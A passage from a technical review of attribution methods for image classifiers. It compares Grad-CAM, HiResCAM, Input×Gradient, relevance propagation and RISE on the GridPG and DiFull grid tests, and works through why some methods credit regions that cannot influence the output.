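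$$f(x) = f_{\text{explain}}\big(f_{\text{pre}}(x)\big).$$

The evaluation treats $f_{\text{pre}}$, the part of the network before a chosen layer, as preprocessing and its output as the input to be explained, so any method can be applied at any layer. Every method was run at the input, a middle layer and the last convolutional layer, and the coarser maps were enlarged to the size of the grid, 448 × 448 pixels.

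### Results on the grids

The table describes Rao and colleagues' results in words because most of their scores appear only in box plots. "Chance" means 0.25, the score of an attribution map spread evenly over the grid.

| Method | GridPG, input layer | GridPG, last layer | DiFull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input×Gradient, Integrated Gradients | Near chance | Good, comparable to Grad-CAM | Near-perfect at every layer |
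| Gradient, guided backpropagation | Near chance | At or slightly above chance | Near-perfect at every layer |
| Relevance propagation, main configuration | Good | Good | Near-perfect at every layer |
| Grad-CAM | Poor | Good | Credits both copies of the class at the last layer |
| Grad-CAM++, Ablation-CAM, Score-CAM | Poor | Mixed | Credit both copies of the class at the last layer |
| Layer-CAM | Weak and noisy | Mixed | Near-perfect at every layer |
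| Occlusion | Mixed | Good | Near-perfect at the input, slightly lower later |
| RISE | Inconsistent | Inconsistent | Inconsistent |

Gradient, Input×Gradient and Integrated Gradients pass DiFull because they satisfy the dummy axiom. Guided backpropagation can violate the axiom in other networks, but it passes here because its altered signal travels only along the network's connections, and none of them leads from the chosen logit to another cell. Relevance propagation passes for the same reason, although rewriting the network without changing its outputs can make relevance flow into the disconnected cells.

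The gradient methods score slightly lower at later layers because the experimenters stretch the attribution maps to the size of the image. In VGG19, one position in the last convolutional layer is 16 pixels wide on the stretched map. Interpolation smooths the step from a credited position to an uncredited one, which spreads credit up to eight pixels into the neighbouring cell. This is an artefact of the stretching, since the layer's own scores are zero there.

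A near-perfect DiFull score is little evidence that a method highlights the right features within the connected cell. In five of the seven networks, global average pooling comes directly after the last convolutional layer, so the gradient of the logit with respect to feature map $k$ is $w^c_k/Z$ at every connected position. The plain gradient map is therefore uniform across those positions. It scores 0.25 on GridPG, where the whole grid is connected, but 1 on DiFull, where the gradient is zero outside the target cell. Within that cell, the butterfly and the sky behind it still receive the same attribution.

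Occlusion passes because covering a disconnected picture leaves the logit unchanged. Its small errors come from windows that straddle a boundary, because any fall in the logit is attributed to all the positions under the window, including the disconnected ones. At the input, the windows are 16 pixels wide and move eight pixels at a time, so one that touches the target cell can extend at most eight pixels beyond it. At later layers, they are five positions wide and move two at a time. In the last layer of VGG19, where each picture is 14 positions wide, a straddling window can reach three positions, or 48 pixels, into the next cell. Smaller windows would reduce the error but require more passes through the network.

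Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Ablation-CAM and Score-CAM fail the test at the last layer, where people normally use them. They concentrate attribution on the top-left and bottom-right cells, which show the same class, although only one of the two pictures can affect the logit. This happens because they give each feature map a single weight for the whole grid. Layer-CAM avoids the problem by using a separate weight for each position. At earlier layers, the four methods do badly in every test. On the input layer of VGG19, they highlighted edges throughout the grid, whatever the class, and their median GridPG score was lower than that of a map that spreads attribution evenly.

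RISE concentrated credit on the right cell in about half of the grids and produced noise in the rest. Its random masks let disconnected pixels share credit with connected ones that are visible at the same time. The number of masks probably isn't the cause. Rao and colleagues used 1,000, fewer than the method's inventors used, but found similar results with 6,000 in a subset of the experiments.

Individual maps can be misleading, but the right and wrong cells are always in the same place in the grid, so many maps can be averaged meaningfully. Rao and colleagues sorted each method's maps for the top-left cell by score, divided them into six groups, with small groups for the best and worst 2%, and averaged each group. For Input×Gradient on DiFull, the averages show credit only at the top left in every group, while those for Grad-CAM show two bright corners.

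### Why the two tests disagree

Input×Gradient is usually applied to the input pixels and Grad-CAM to the last layer. In this setup, Grad-CAM scores far higher than Input×Gradient on GridPG but lower on DiFull. Nearly as much of Input×Gradient's positive attribution fell outside the target cell as inside it on GridPG, whereas all of it fell inside on DiFull.

GridPG measures whether a map separates the target class from the others when every picture in the grid can affect the output. The gradient at the pixels is too noisy for that, but Grad-CAM does it well. DiFull measures whether a map leaves out pictures that could not have affected the output. A method chosen by its GridPG score alone could still assign attribution to disconnected pictures.

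Grad-CAM scores lower on DiFull than on GridPG, but cutting the connections may not explain the whole drop, because DiFull also repeats a class within the grid. The repeat probably causes most of the drop. Grad-CAM tends to highlight a class's features wherever they appear, which is correct when every picture is connected but not when only one is. A DiFull grid of four different classes would separate the two effects, but the published results don't include one.

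Some of the differences between methods on GridPG also disappear when the methods are compared at the same layer. At the last convolutional layer, Input×Gradient and Integrated Gradients localise about as well as Grad-CAM. Rao and colleagues measured the scores across the full depth of all seven networks and found that the two gradient methods improved steadily towards the last layer, while Grad-CAM scored poorly until close to the end. Relevance propagation scored highly throughout, but only with certain settings.

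The methods are also more likely to do well on the same grids when they are all applied at the last layer. On VGG19, the GridPG scores of Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM had a strong rank correlation when both were applied at the last layer, but a correlation of only about 0.3 when Integrated Gradients was applied at the input instead.

*Playing the network backward* (2026) reports something similar for the ordinary pointing game, which uses one picture and checks whether the highest-scoring pixel lies on the object. A common version counts a hit if any of the pixels tied for the highest score is on the object. This favours coarse maps, where hundreds or thousands of pixels can tie. Choosing one of the tied pixels at random removed most of the advantage of LIME and KernelSHAP, two methods that score whole blocks of pixels. Averaging every map over the same blocks of 16 × 16 pixels narrowed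 the gap between the leading methods. In both cases, some of the apparent difference between methods came from how coarsely they score, although equalising resolution is not the same as equalising the layer, because a blurred pixel map still explains the whole network.

When a coarse map is enough, Rao and colleagues suggest using Input×Gradient or Integrated Gradients at the last convolutional layer as an alternative to Grad-CAM. Applied there, both methods do about as well as Grad-CAM on GridPG and, unlike Grad-CAM, they pass DiFull. Like Grad-CAM's maps, the resulting maps explain only the classification head.

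### The grids in 2025 and 2026

Recent studies have mostly used GridPG, in which every cell can affect every logit. *How to Probe* (Gairola, Böhle and colleagues, 2025) uses it to evaluate explanations of ImageNet classifiers. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) scores pixels instead of the amount of positive attribution. It finds the pixels that are certain to stay among the highest-scoring $K$ per cent of the grid under small changes to the input, and measures what share of them lies in the target cell. This tests whether the localisation is stable, but it can't show whether the network used another cell, because all the cells remain connected to the output.

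In *DAVE*, Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026) applied GridPG to vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and exchange information between every pair of patches. Their method, DAVE, starts from Input×Gradient, removes the part of the gradient that comes from changes in the network's internal weighting of the patches, and averages the result over 50 slightly rotated, shifted and noisy copies of the image. They tested it on 500 grids, each with four pictures arranged 2 × 2.

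On four ordinary transformers, Input×Gradient scored between 30% and 33%, close to the 25% that an evenly spread map would score, and Integrated Gradients scored between 32% and 40%. Two adaptations of relevance propagation to transformers scored between 37% and 58%, and DAVE scored between 51% and 66%. Gradient methods are therefore weak at the input layer in transformers too, as Rao and colleagues had found in convolutional networks.

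Wróbel and colleagues also tested two B-cos transformers, which are designed so that their weights can be used as explanations. Input×Gradient scored about 55% on these. The attribution formula was the same, so the difference must come from the network. A GridPG score therefore depends on the network as well as the method, and a method that does badly on one network may do much better on another.

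Two details make the scores harder to compare. Some of the competing methods score whole patches, and the experimenters stretched those scores to pixels, so the methods are not compared at equal layers. Wróbel and colleagues leave out any grid on which a map has no positive attribution, while Rao and colleagues give it a score of 0. If ten maps out of a hundred had no positive attribution and the other ninety averaged 0.6, the average score would be 0.6 under the first rule and 0.54 under the second.

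On the ordinary transformer where DAVE did best, about a third of its positive credit still fell outside the target cell. We can't tell from GridPG how much of that credit was wrong, because each picture could have affected the logits of the other three. We could measure it with DiFull, but the detailed results by family still come from the convolutional networks that Rao and colleagues tested.

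## Why do class activation maps highlight regions the network cannot see?

When Grad-CAM credits the second butterfly in a DiFull grid, the mistake comes from an averaging step in its formula. Write $g^k_{ij} = \partial f_c/\partial A^k_{ij}$ for the gradient of the logit with respect to feature map $k$ at position $(i,j)$. Grad-CAM averages this gradient over all $Z$ positions, which gives one weight per feature map, and then multiplies the whole map by that weight:

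$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} g^k_{ij}, \qquad \text{Grad-CAM}_{ij} = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij}\Big).$$

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, proposed leaving the averaging out. Their method, HiResCAM, multiplies each activation by the gradient at its own position:

$$\text{HiResCAM}_{ij} = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k g^k_{ij} A^k_{ij}\Big).$$

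Suppose a single feature map has two positions with activations (4, 4), and the head's weights are (1, 0). The logit is 1 × 4 + 0 × 4 = 4, so the second position is disconnected. The gradient equals the weights, (1, 0). Grad-CAM averages the gradient to ½ and multiplies both activations by it, which gives (2, 2). HiResCAM multiplies each activation by its own gradient, which gives (4, 0), the amount each position added to the logit.

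If the second activation rises to 8, the logit is still 4 and HiResCAM still gives (4, 0), but Grad-CAM now gives (2, 4). The disconnected position gets twice as much credit as the only position that affects the logit, and the scores add up to 6 instead of 4. Within one feature map, Grad-CAM's scores before the ReLU are proportional to the activations. The head affects them only through its average weight, so heads with weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (½, ½) all produce the map (2, 4), although their logits are 4, 8 and 6.

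Averaging the weights can also hide a position that raises the logit. With activations (4, 4) and weights (1, −3), the first position raises the logit by 4 and the second lowers it by 12. The average weight is −1, so Grad-CAM gives both positions −4, and the ReLU turns both into 0. HiResCAM keeps the 4. A disconnection test would not catch this error because both positions are connected to the logit.

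Real networks have hundreds of feature maps, and the errors from different maps can add up or cancel. A second butterfly activates mostly the same maps as the first, and those maps tend to have positive weights for the butterfly class, so the errors add up. A patch of sky mostly activates other maps. This is why Grad-CAM highlights the second butterfly in a DiFull grid rather than everything in the disconnected cells.

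*Grad-CAM++* (2017) had already criticised the averaging for a different reason, arguing that Grad-CAM localises objects poorly when a class occurs several times in a picture. It replaced the plain average of the gradients with a weighted one. This still gives each feature map a single weight, so the method can still highlight disconnected positions.

### What HiResCAM guarantees

Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM is exact for networks whose last feature maps go straight into one fully connected layer. Such a layer has a separate weight $w^k_{ij}$ for every position in every feature map, and the logit is

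$$f_c = b_c + \sum_{i,j}\sum_k w^k_{ij}A^k_{ij}.$$

The gradient with respect to $A^k_{ij}$ is $w^k_{ij}$. Before the ReLU, HiResCAM's score at a position is therefore the amount the position adds to the logit, and the scores over all positions sum to $f_c - b_c$. Draelos and Carin compare this to linear regression, where a feature's contribution to the prediction is its coefficient times its value. If a position is disconnected in the head, all of its weights are zero, so its score is also zero.

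The formula is also Input×Gradient, applied to the last feature maps instead of the pixels and summed over the maps. Rao and colleagues recommended Input×Gradient at that layer as an alternative to Grad-CAM, so the two groups reached nearly the same advice.

The guarantee covers positions in the last feature maps, not pixels, and it does not extend to networks with several fully connected layers in a row. In those networks, a position can get a score of zero even if it contributed much of the logit, as with $1 - \text{ReLU}(1-x)$ at $x = 2$. But a disconnected position has a zero gradient no matter how many layers follow, so HiResCAM passes a disconnection test at the layer it scores, even in networks where its other scores may be wrong.

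### Where the averaging makes no difference

With global average pooling, the gradient is $w^c_k/Z$ at every position, so averaging it over positions leaves it unchanged. Draelos and Carin prove that in these networks Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give identical maps at the last convolutional layer. Grad-CAM generalises an older method, CAM, which multiplies each feature map by the head's weight for it. CAM's map is the same as the other two except for a constant factor of $1/Z$, which disappears when the software rescales the map for display. ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets all use global average pooling.

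Grad-CAM and HiResCAM also agree if several dense layers follow the pooling. Write $a^k$ for the average of feature map $k$. The logit depends on the positions only through these averages, so by the chain rule

$$g^k_{ij} = \frac{1}{Z}\,\frac{\partial f_c}{\partial a^k},$$

which is the same at every position. A recent comparison illustrates this. Bhavikatti and Stamp (2026), in *A Comparison of Malware Image Transformations Using Grad-CAM and Hybrid Learning Models*, turned 17,000 malware files into pictures and trained MobileNetV2, a small convolutional network, to recognise which of 17 families each file belonged to. They wanted to know whether HiResCAM gave meaningfully better maps than Grad-CAM. Their network pools each feature map and then applies two dense layers, and the two methods' maps differed by about 4 × 10⁻⁸ on average, which is small enough to be rounding error. The design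 of the network had settled the comparison in advance.

The agreement holds only for the feature maps that feed the average. In earlier layers, the gradient from the logit has passed through filters and ReLU units, so it varies by position, and averaging it loses information again.

Someone who applies Grad-CAM to the last layer of an ordinary ResNet is therefore safe from this particular failure. It appears only when something makes the head treat positions unequally, and DiFull does exactly that. Its head averages over the positions $V$ of one grid cell, so the gradient is $w^c_k/|V|$ inside the cell and zero outside. Grad-CAM then averages over the whole grid:

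$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\cdot|V|\cdot\frac{w^c_k}{|V|} = \frac{w^c_k}{Z}.$$

Grad-CAM would have used the same weight if the head had averaged over the entire grid. Given the same feature maps, it therefore produces the same attribution map before and after the cut, and this map is wrong after the cut.

One possible objection for ResNets is that the test itself causes the failure it detects. Rao and colleagues reply that the failure could matter in practice when a model learns to rely on a fixed region of the image. This reply is weak for networks with global average pooling, because their heads have one weight per feature map and cannot learn to weight one position more than another. The earlier layers might learn to respond only in one region, but then the feature maps would be close to zero elsewhere, and Grad-CAM would correctly leave those areas dark.

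It applies more strongly to networks with a separate weight for each position. Draelos and Carin mention a model that predicted pneumonia from metal tokens in the scans. Suppose the token is always in the top left corner, and a network with separate weights has learned to use metal only there. For a patient with a pacemaker, the feature map for metal might have an activation of 4 at both the token and the pacemaker, with weights of 1 and 0, as in the example at the start of this section. Grad-CAM would highlight the token and the pacemaker equally, and a doctor could easily conclude that the network had found something near the heart.

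### A network with random weights

The two-position example proves that Grad-CAM can credit a disconnected position, but not that it usually does. Taimeskhanov and colleagues derived the credit to expect in a small network before any training. Their network has one convolutional layer with $K$ filters, a ReLU, a pooling step that keeps the largest value in each block, and a linear layer with a separate weight for every position. They set the weights from the lower half of the pooled maps to zero and draw the filters and all the other weights independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $\tau^2$. If $K$ is greater than 20, the expected Grad-CAM score at any position satisfies

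$$\mathbb{E}\big[\text{Grad-CAM}_{ij}\big] \;\ge\; \frac{K-20}{\sqrt{K}}\,\sqrt{\frac{h'w'}{16\pi}}\;\frac{\tau^2}{hw}\;\lVert m\rVert_2 .$$

Here $m$ is the patch of the image under the filter at that position, and $\lVert m\rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values. The feature maps measure $h \times w$ before pooling and $h' \times w'$ after it. The right-hand side is positive unless the patch is completely black. So on average, Grad-CAM gives positive credit to every patch with any brightness in the lower half of the image, even though the network can use only a strip of that half along the boundary.

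The proof depends on the final ReLU. Each $\alpha_k$ is an average of random weights centred on zero and is independent of the activations. For any given set of filters, the sum $\sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij}$ therefore follows a normal distribution centred on zero, with a spread that grows with the activations at that position. The ReLU replaces the negative half of this distribution with zeros and keeps the positive half, so the average is positive. The rest of the proof bounds how far the activations can fall below their typical size. The number 20 comes only from this bound, since the exact expression is positive for any number of filters.

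The positive expected score is unremarkable, because the ReLU would give any symmetric noise a positive average. For a given non-black patch, the score is zero in about half of all random networks. More importantly, the bound does not depend on whether the position is connected. A patch in the disconnected half has the same expected score as an identical patch in the connected half, so before training a Grad-CAM map contains no information about which half the experimenter cut off.

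Taimeskhanov and colleagues defend their use of a single linear layer by noting that this design has dominated since ResNet. But ResNets average each feature map before that layer, whereas the linear layer in the theorem has a separate weight for every position. VGG networks are closer to the theorem because their first dense layer also has separate weights for each position, although two more dense layers follow it.

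### A classifier that cannot use the bottom of the picture

To test whether the problem persists after training, Taimeskhanov and colleagues trained the masked VGG16 introduced earlier, in which the bottom 54 of the image's 224 rows of pixels have no path to the output. They removed the network's last pooling step to enlarge the final grid, so that the cut would do less damage. The masked network was a reasonable classifier, though less accurate than the same network without the cut. Its first choice among ImageNet's thousand classes was correct for 66.5% of validation images, against 71.5% for the uncut network, and the correct class was among its first five choices for 87.0%, against 90.4%. (One figure caption in the paper swaps the two networks.)

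The experimenters then needed pictures with something worth highlighting in the bottom 54 rows, which they call the dead zone. They picked 100 animal classes from ImageNet and made two datasets with one picture per class. As in DiFull, each picture shows its class twice:

- For STACK-MIX, they joined the top 170 rows of one validation photograph to the bottom 54 rows of another photograph of the same class.
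- For STACK-GEN, they had an image generator, DALL·E 3, draw one animal stacked on top of another of the same kind, then cropped the result so that one of the animals was mostly in the dead zone. These pictures have no visible seam.

They tested eight methods and measured the credit in the dead zone with a ratio of L2 norms. Let $\Lambda$ be the attribution map after stretching to the size of the image. Then

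$$\mu = 100 \times \frac{\lVert \Lambda_{\text{rows 171–224}}\rVert_2}{\lVert \Lambda\rVert_2},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_2$ is again the square root of the sum of squares. Three of the methods are new here. XGrad-CAM rescales the gradients by the activations before averaging them. Opti-CAM searches for the weights that maximise the class score when the resulting map is used to mask the image. EigenCAM takes the main pattern shared by the feature maps and uses neither the gradient nor the class.

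| Method | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN | Squared mass in the dead zone for a map with the STACK-MIX average |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0% |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 ± 10.3 | 18.5 ± 10.6 | 4% |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 ± 9.9 | 20.8 ± 9.6 | 4% |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 ± 13.4 | 21.6 ± 11.6 | 5% |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8 ± 9.0 | 22.8 ± 9.0 | 6% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 ± 8.1 | 28.5 ± 7.9 | 8% |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7 ± 7.9 | 32.0 ± 7.8 | 11% |
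| EigenCAM | 51.7 ± 19.7 | 55.8 ± 21.6 | 27% |

The score of 22.7 is a ratio of square roots, not a percentage of the credit. A uniform map would score $100\sqrt{54/224} \approx 49$, not 24. Squaring 0.227 gives the share of the squared mass, which is about 5%. But Grad-CAM's scores vary a lot from picture to picture, and squaring gives the worst maps more weight. If the ± figures are standard deviations, the average share of squared mass is nearer 7%.

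These numbers also cannot be compared directly with the localisation scores from the image grids, which add up the credit without squaring it. Suppose a map has one constant brightness in the dead zone and another everywhere else. If it scores 22.7, the dead zone is about 41% as bright as the rest and holds about 12% of the unsquared credit. A map with a few bright peaks could have the same score and a quite different share. The scores still rank the methods, and they show that seven of the eight misplace some credit after training, though only EigenCAM does worse than a uniform map.

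Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM don't use gradients, but they also highlight disconnected regions. Both give each feature map a single weight based on its effect on the class score. Only the map's connected positions produce that effect, but the weight applies to every position. The problem therefore comes from using one weight per feature map, however that weight is calculated.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues point out that Grad-CAM passes a well-known sanity check, which tests whether randomising a network's weights changes the attribution map. Grad-CAM can pass this check and still highlight regions the network cannot see. Randomising the head changes the average weight of each feature map, and therefore the Grad-CAM map, but moving a weight from one position to another leaves that average unchanged.

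The experiment is limited to one architecture and 200 pictures, all chosen to provoke the failure. It also misses some of the error in the last layer. Nine of the 14 rows in the last feature maps have no connection to the output, so a Grad-CAM map describes that layer wrongly wherever it credits any of them. The experiment counts only the credit given to the bottom 54 rows of pixels, which leaves out part of this error because some pixels covered by the disconnected rows can still affect the output through the rows above.

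### HiResCAM's opposite error

Those same pixels are also a problem for HiResCAM, which leaves too much of the image dark. Its scores are zero in the bottom nine rows of the 14 × 14 grid. When the map is stretched to the size of the image, it fades to zero between the centre of the fifth row of cells, 72 pixels from the top, and the centre of the sixth, 88 pixels from the top. The remaining 136 of the 224 pixel rows are blank. They make up 61% of the image, although only 24% of the image is disconnected.

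The 82 rows of pixels between the end of the map and the start of the dead zone, more than a third of the image, can affect the output but receive no attribution. They probably do affect it, because the object in an ImageNet photograph is usually near the middle, and the middle lies 112 pixels from the top, inside this band. Taimeskhanov and colleagues explain the small loss of accuracy by the centring of the photographs and the information left in the upper part of the image. A loss of just five percentage points would be surprising if the network had used only the top 88 rows. More likely, the positions that are still connected pick up much of the object through their wide receptive fields.

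The error here comes from stretching HiResCAM's map over the image, as it does for Grad-CAM under layer masking. HiResCAM's scores for the last feature maps are not the cause, since the positions in the bottom nine rows contributed nothing. HiResCAM still gets a perfect score in the table because the measure counts only credit in the dead zone.

### Networks that nobody has masked

Draelos and Carin looked for the failure in networks without a cut. They trained variants of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 on PASCAL VOC 2012, a set of photographs of 20 kinds of object. Both variants replace global average pooling with a fully connected layer that has a weight for each position, because the two methods would otherwise have given the same maps. Across the 20 classes, the average L2 distance between the Grad-CAM map and the true contributions of the positions ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for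 aeroplanes.

HiResCAM's distance was zero throughout, as the proof guarantees, because its scores are the true contributions in these networks. Grad-CAM's distances show that its maps were wrong in trained networks without any disconnected region. They do not show whether the misplaced credit went to positions with almost no influence or shifted between positions that all mattered.

People may well prefer Grad-CAM's maps even though they are less accurate. Draelos and Carin showed paid workers Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps from the ResNet variant side by side for 250 image-class pairs. For most classes, the workers more often judged the Grad-CAM highlight larger, smoother and more focused on the object. For dogs, 71% of answers called the Grad-CAM highlight larger and 14% the HiResCAM one, but for potted plants the figures were 22% and 68%. Grad-CAM also matched hand-drawn outlines slightly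 better. On the ResNet variant, its average overlap with them (the shared area divided by the total area covered by either) was 31.8%, against 29.1% for HiResCAM. Draelos and Carin suggest that Grad-CAM spreads credit beyond the places the network used, which helps it cover a whole object but makes it worse at explaining a prediction.

Two published examples come from a network trained on chest scans. For two lung abnormalities, HiResCAM highlighted the lungs, while Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall. We can't tell from two chosen examples how often this happens, but they show what the error could look like to a doctor.

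In object detectors, positions are unequal without any change to the architecture. A detector gives each detection its own score, taken from a particular place in its output grid. *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection* (2019) applied Grad-CAM to YOLOv2, a widely used detector, on a picture of three boats. The map for the right-most boat highlighted all three. Like Draelos and Carin, the paper attributes this to summing the gradients over all positions, which discards their information about where the detected object is. Its remedy, DetGrad-CAM, skips the sum. Rao and colleagues identify DetGrad-CAM with Input×Gradient at the last layer, which makes it the same calculation as HiResCAM before the ReLU.

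The boats are only one example, and the other two boats could have had some influence, because a detector can use an object's surroundings as evidence. But the pattern in this standard detector is the same one that DiFull produces with two butterflies.

Grad-CAM users can check whether a network is at risk without cutting any of its connections. Grad-CAM computes the gradient at every position before averaging, so users can look at whether each feature map's gradient is the same everywhere. If it is, the averaging does no harm. If it isn't, multiplying the already computed gradients and activations position by position gives the HiResCAM map, and the difference between the two maps shows how much the averaging changed.

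## Why do relevance propagation, random masking and some Shapley values credit inputs without influence?

Relevance propagation, RISE and some Shapley values can credit an input that has no influence on the output. Grad-CAM credits disconnected positions because it gives each feature map a single weight, but these methods have no such weight. Relevance propagation can follow a signal that the network later cancels. RISE gives an ignored pixel the average score instead of zero. Some Shapley values credit an ignored input because it is correlated with one that the model uses.

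### Relevance propagation and cancelled signals

Relevance propagation needs a rule for dividing each unit's share of the logit, called its relevance, among the units that feed it. A common one, the $z^+$ rule, counts only positive contributions. If unit $i$ has activation $a_i$ and feeds unit $j$ with weight $w_{ij}$, it contributes $z_{ij} = a_i w_{ij}$, and its relevance is

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}^+}{\sum_k z_{kj}^+}\, R_j,$$

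where $z^+$ is $z$ if $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose three inputs contribute 3, 1 and −2 to a unit, which gives it a value and a relevance of 2. The rule ignores the −2 and divides the relevance in the ratio 3 to 1, so the inputs get 1.5, 0.5 and 0.

Relevance propagation passes DiFull because an input with a weight of zero contributes nothing and so receives no relevance. In the supplement to their study, however, Rao and colleagues show how to rebuild a DiFull network so that it gives the same logits but relevance propagation fails the test. They insert a linear layer between the last feature maps and the classification head. Most of its units pass on what the head uses from the connected cell. Two extra units take input from the disconnected cells. One outputs the sum of all the activations in those cells, and the other outputs the negative of that sum. The next layer gives both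 units the same weight, so their contributions cancel whatever the disconnected cells contain.

Suppose the connected cell contributes 1 to the logit, and the two extra units contribute +9 and −9. The output is still 1 + 9 − 9 = 1. The positive contributions add up to 10, so the $z^+$ rule passes 0.1 to the connected cell and 0.9 to the unit contributing +9. That unit's only inputs are the disconnected cells, so they receive the whole 0.9. If the extra units contribute $+c$ and $-c$ instead, the disconnected cells' share is $c/(1+c)$, which approaches 1 as $c$ grows. When Rao and colleagues rebuilt VGG19 in this way, nearly all the credit moved to the disconnected cells.

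A rule that keeps the signs would avoid this error. It divides each contribution by the total, so it passes back 1, +9 and −9, and the last two cancel at every disconnected position. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) notes that this signed rule is the same as Input×Gradient in networks made only of linear layers, ReLU and max pooling. The main configuration in the grid experiments uses a version of the signed rule for fully connected layers and the $z^+$ rule for all convolutional layers but the first. Whether the extra pair diverts credit therefore depends on the rule applied to the layer that the pair feeds.

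Other rules fall in between, such as the $\gamma$ rule, which multiplies positive contributions by $1+\gamma$ and leaves negative ones unchanged. With the common setting of $\gamma = 0.25$, the contributions in the example become 1.25, 11.25 and −9, which sum to 3.5. The disconnected cells then receive a net (11.25 − 9)/3.5, or about 0.64, of the relevance. Rao and colleagues found that the rule localised poorly on GridPG with small values of $\gamma$, especially at the input, and well with large values. They attribute the improvement to suppressing negative contributions, but this suppression also makes a rule vulnerable to cancelled signals.

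### Does a cancelled path count as influence?

Arguably, the disconnected cells did take part in the computation. Their activations reach the next layer, and deleting the unit with the negative sum would raise the output from 1 to 10. Anyone trying to prune the network or understand its wiring would need to know this.

The $z^+$ rule also describes the wiring poorly, because it reports the +9 and leaves out the −9. People usually read an attribution map as explaining the output for this input, not as predicting what would happen if someone edited the network. No change to the disconnected cells can alter the output, so the map credits them with an influence they cannot have.

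The map also changes even though the function does not, which violates implementation invariance. Sarpong and Commey define this property as giving identical attributions to functionally equivalent models, meaning models for which $f(x) = g(x)$ for every $x$, however different their internals. Gradient, Input×Gradient and Integrated Gradients have the property because a derivative depends only on how the output changes with the input. The $z^+$ rule does not, because it depends on how the designer arranged the contributions.

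Implementation invariance affects how much we can learn from a disconnection test. A region can lack influence because no path leads from it to the output or because the paths cancel. DiFull tests only the case without a path. But any network that ignores a region computes the same function as one that multiplies the region by zero at the input, which removes every path. An implementation-invariant method that gives the region zero in the second network must therefore also give it zero in the first. For a method without this property, a perfect DiFull score doesn't show what happens when paths cancel. Invariance isn't enough, though, since a method that gave every pixel the same nonzero score in every network would be invariant but always wrong about disconnected regions.

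Nobody has reason to add a cancelling pair to a real network, and Rao and colleagues don't claim that training produces one. Their construction proves that the $z^+$ rule can be almost completely wrong, but it doesn't show how often that happens.

Batch normalisation raises the same problem in ordinary networks. After training, a user can either treat its fixed scaling and shift as a separate layer or merge them into the previous layer, without changing the network's output. Suppose pixels A and B contribute 3 and −1 to a unit, so its value is 2. Batch normalisation then multiplies this by −1 and adds 5, giving 3. If the layers are merged, A contributes −3 and B contributes +1, so the $z^+$ rule credits B. If batch normalisation stays separate, the unit contributes −2 to the result and gets no relevance, so neither pixel gets any. Rao and colleagues merged the layers in their experiments.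 Researchers who report relevance maps should state which option they used.

### Maps that barely depend on the class

Leaving out negative contributions can also make the map insensitive to the class it is meant to explain. When Sixt and colleagues used the $z^+$ rule on VGG16 to explain the Persian cat and King Charles spaniel logits for the same photograph, the two maps were almost identical.

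Sixt and colleagues' explanation is that each layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix without negative entries, and a long product of such matrices tends towards one that maps every starting vector to the same direction. For example, a layer might divide the relevance of its first unit 0.7 to 0.3 between two lower units, and that of its second unit 0.4 to 0.6. If one class starts with all its relevance on the first unit and another with all of it on the second, their shares on the first lower unit differ by 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. After another such layer the shares are 0.61 and 0.52, a difference of 0.09, and after four layers the difference is less than 0.01. By then, the map hardly depends on which class the user asked about. Negative entries can prevent this, and Sixt and colleagues consider them crucial.

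DiFull cannot detect this failure because the mixing happens only between units that share connections, and no connection in DiFull leads from one cell to another. A map of the top-left cell could look the same for a cat logit and a dog logit and still get a perfect score. The theorem behind the explanation excludes cases where two columns of the limiting matrix are orthogonal, as they are for units that have no lower units in common.

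GridPG is better suited to revealing it, because each class should give a map concentrated in a different cell. The main configuration of relevance propagation did well on this test, probably because it keeps the signs in the head. The convolutional layers then have to preserve the location of the evidence for each class but don't have to distinguish the classes.

### RISE and the average score

RISE fails for a simpler reason. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, define the importance of a pixel $\lambda$ as the expected output over random masks that leave it visible:

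$$S(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x \odot M) \,\big|\, M(\lambda) = 1\big].$$

The mask $M$ is 1 where a pixel is visible and 0 where it is hidden, and $\odot$ means multiplying pixel by pixel. Suppose $f$ ignores $\lambda$, and whether the mask hides $\lambda$ is independent of which of the other pixels it hides. Then knowing that $\lambda$ is visible tells us nothing about the output, and the condition drops out:

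$$S(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x \odot M)\big].$$

RISE gives an ignored pixel the average output over all masks. If the output is a probability, this average is positive, so RISE violates the dummy axiom even with unlimited masks.

A calculation on a 2 × 2 grid shows how much this can matter. The numbers follow from the formula and are not experimental results. Let the output be 1 if the top-left cell is visible and 0 if it isn't, and let each mask keep each cell with probability 0.5. The top-left cell gets a score of 1, because the output is always 1 when it is visible. Each of the other cells gets 0.5, because the top-left cell is visible in half of the masks that keep them. The localisation score is

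$$\frac{1}{1 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5} = 0.4.$$

If we subtract the average output of 0.5 from every score, the cells get 0.5, 0, 0 and 0, and the localisation score rises to 1.

The raw score also depends on choices unrelated to the picture. If each mask keeps a cell with probability 0.1, the ignored cells get 0.1 each, and the localisation score is about 0.77. If the user explains a logit instead of a probability, adding 1 to the logits of all classes leaves every probability unchanged but raises all four RISE scores by 1, which lowers the localisation score from 0.4 to 2/6.5, or about 0.31.

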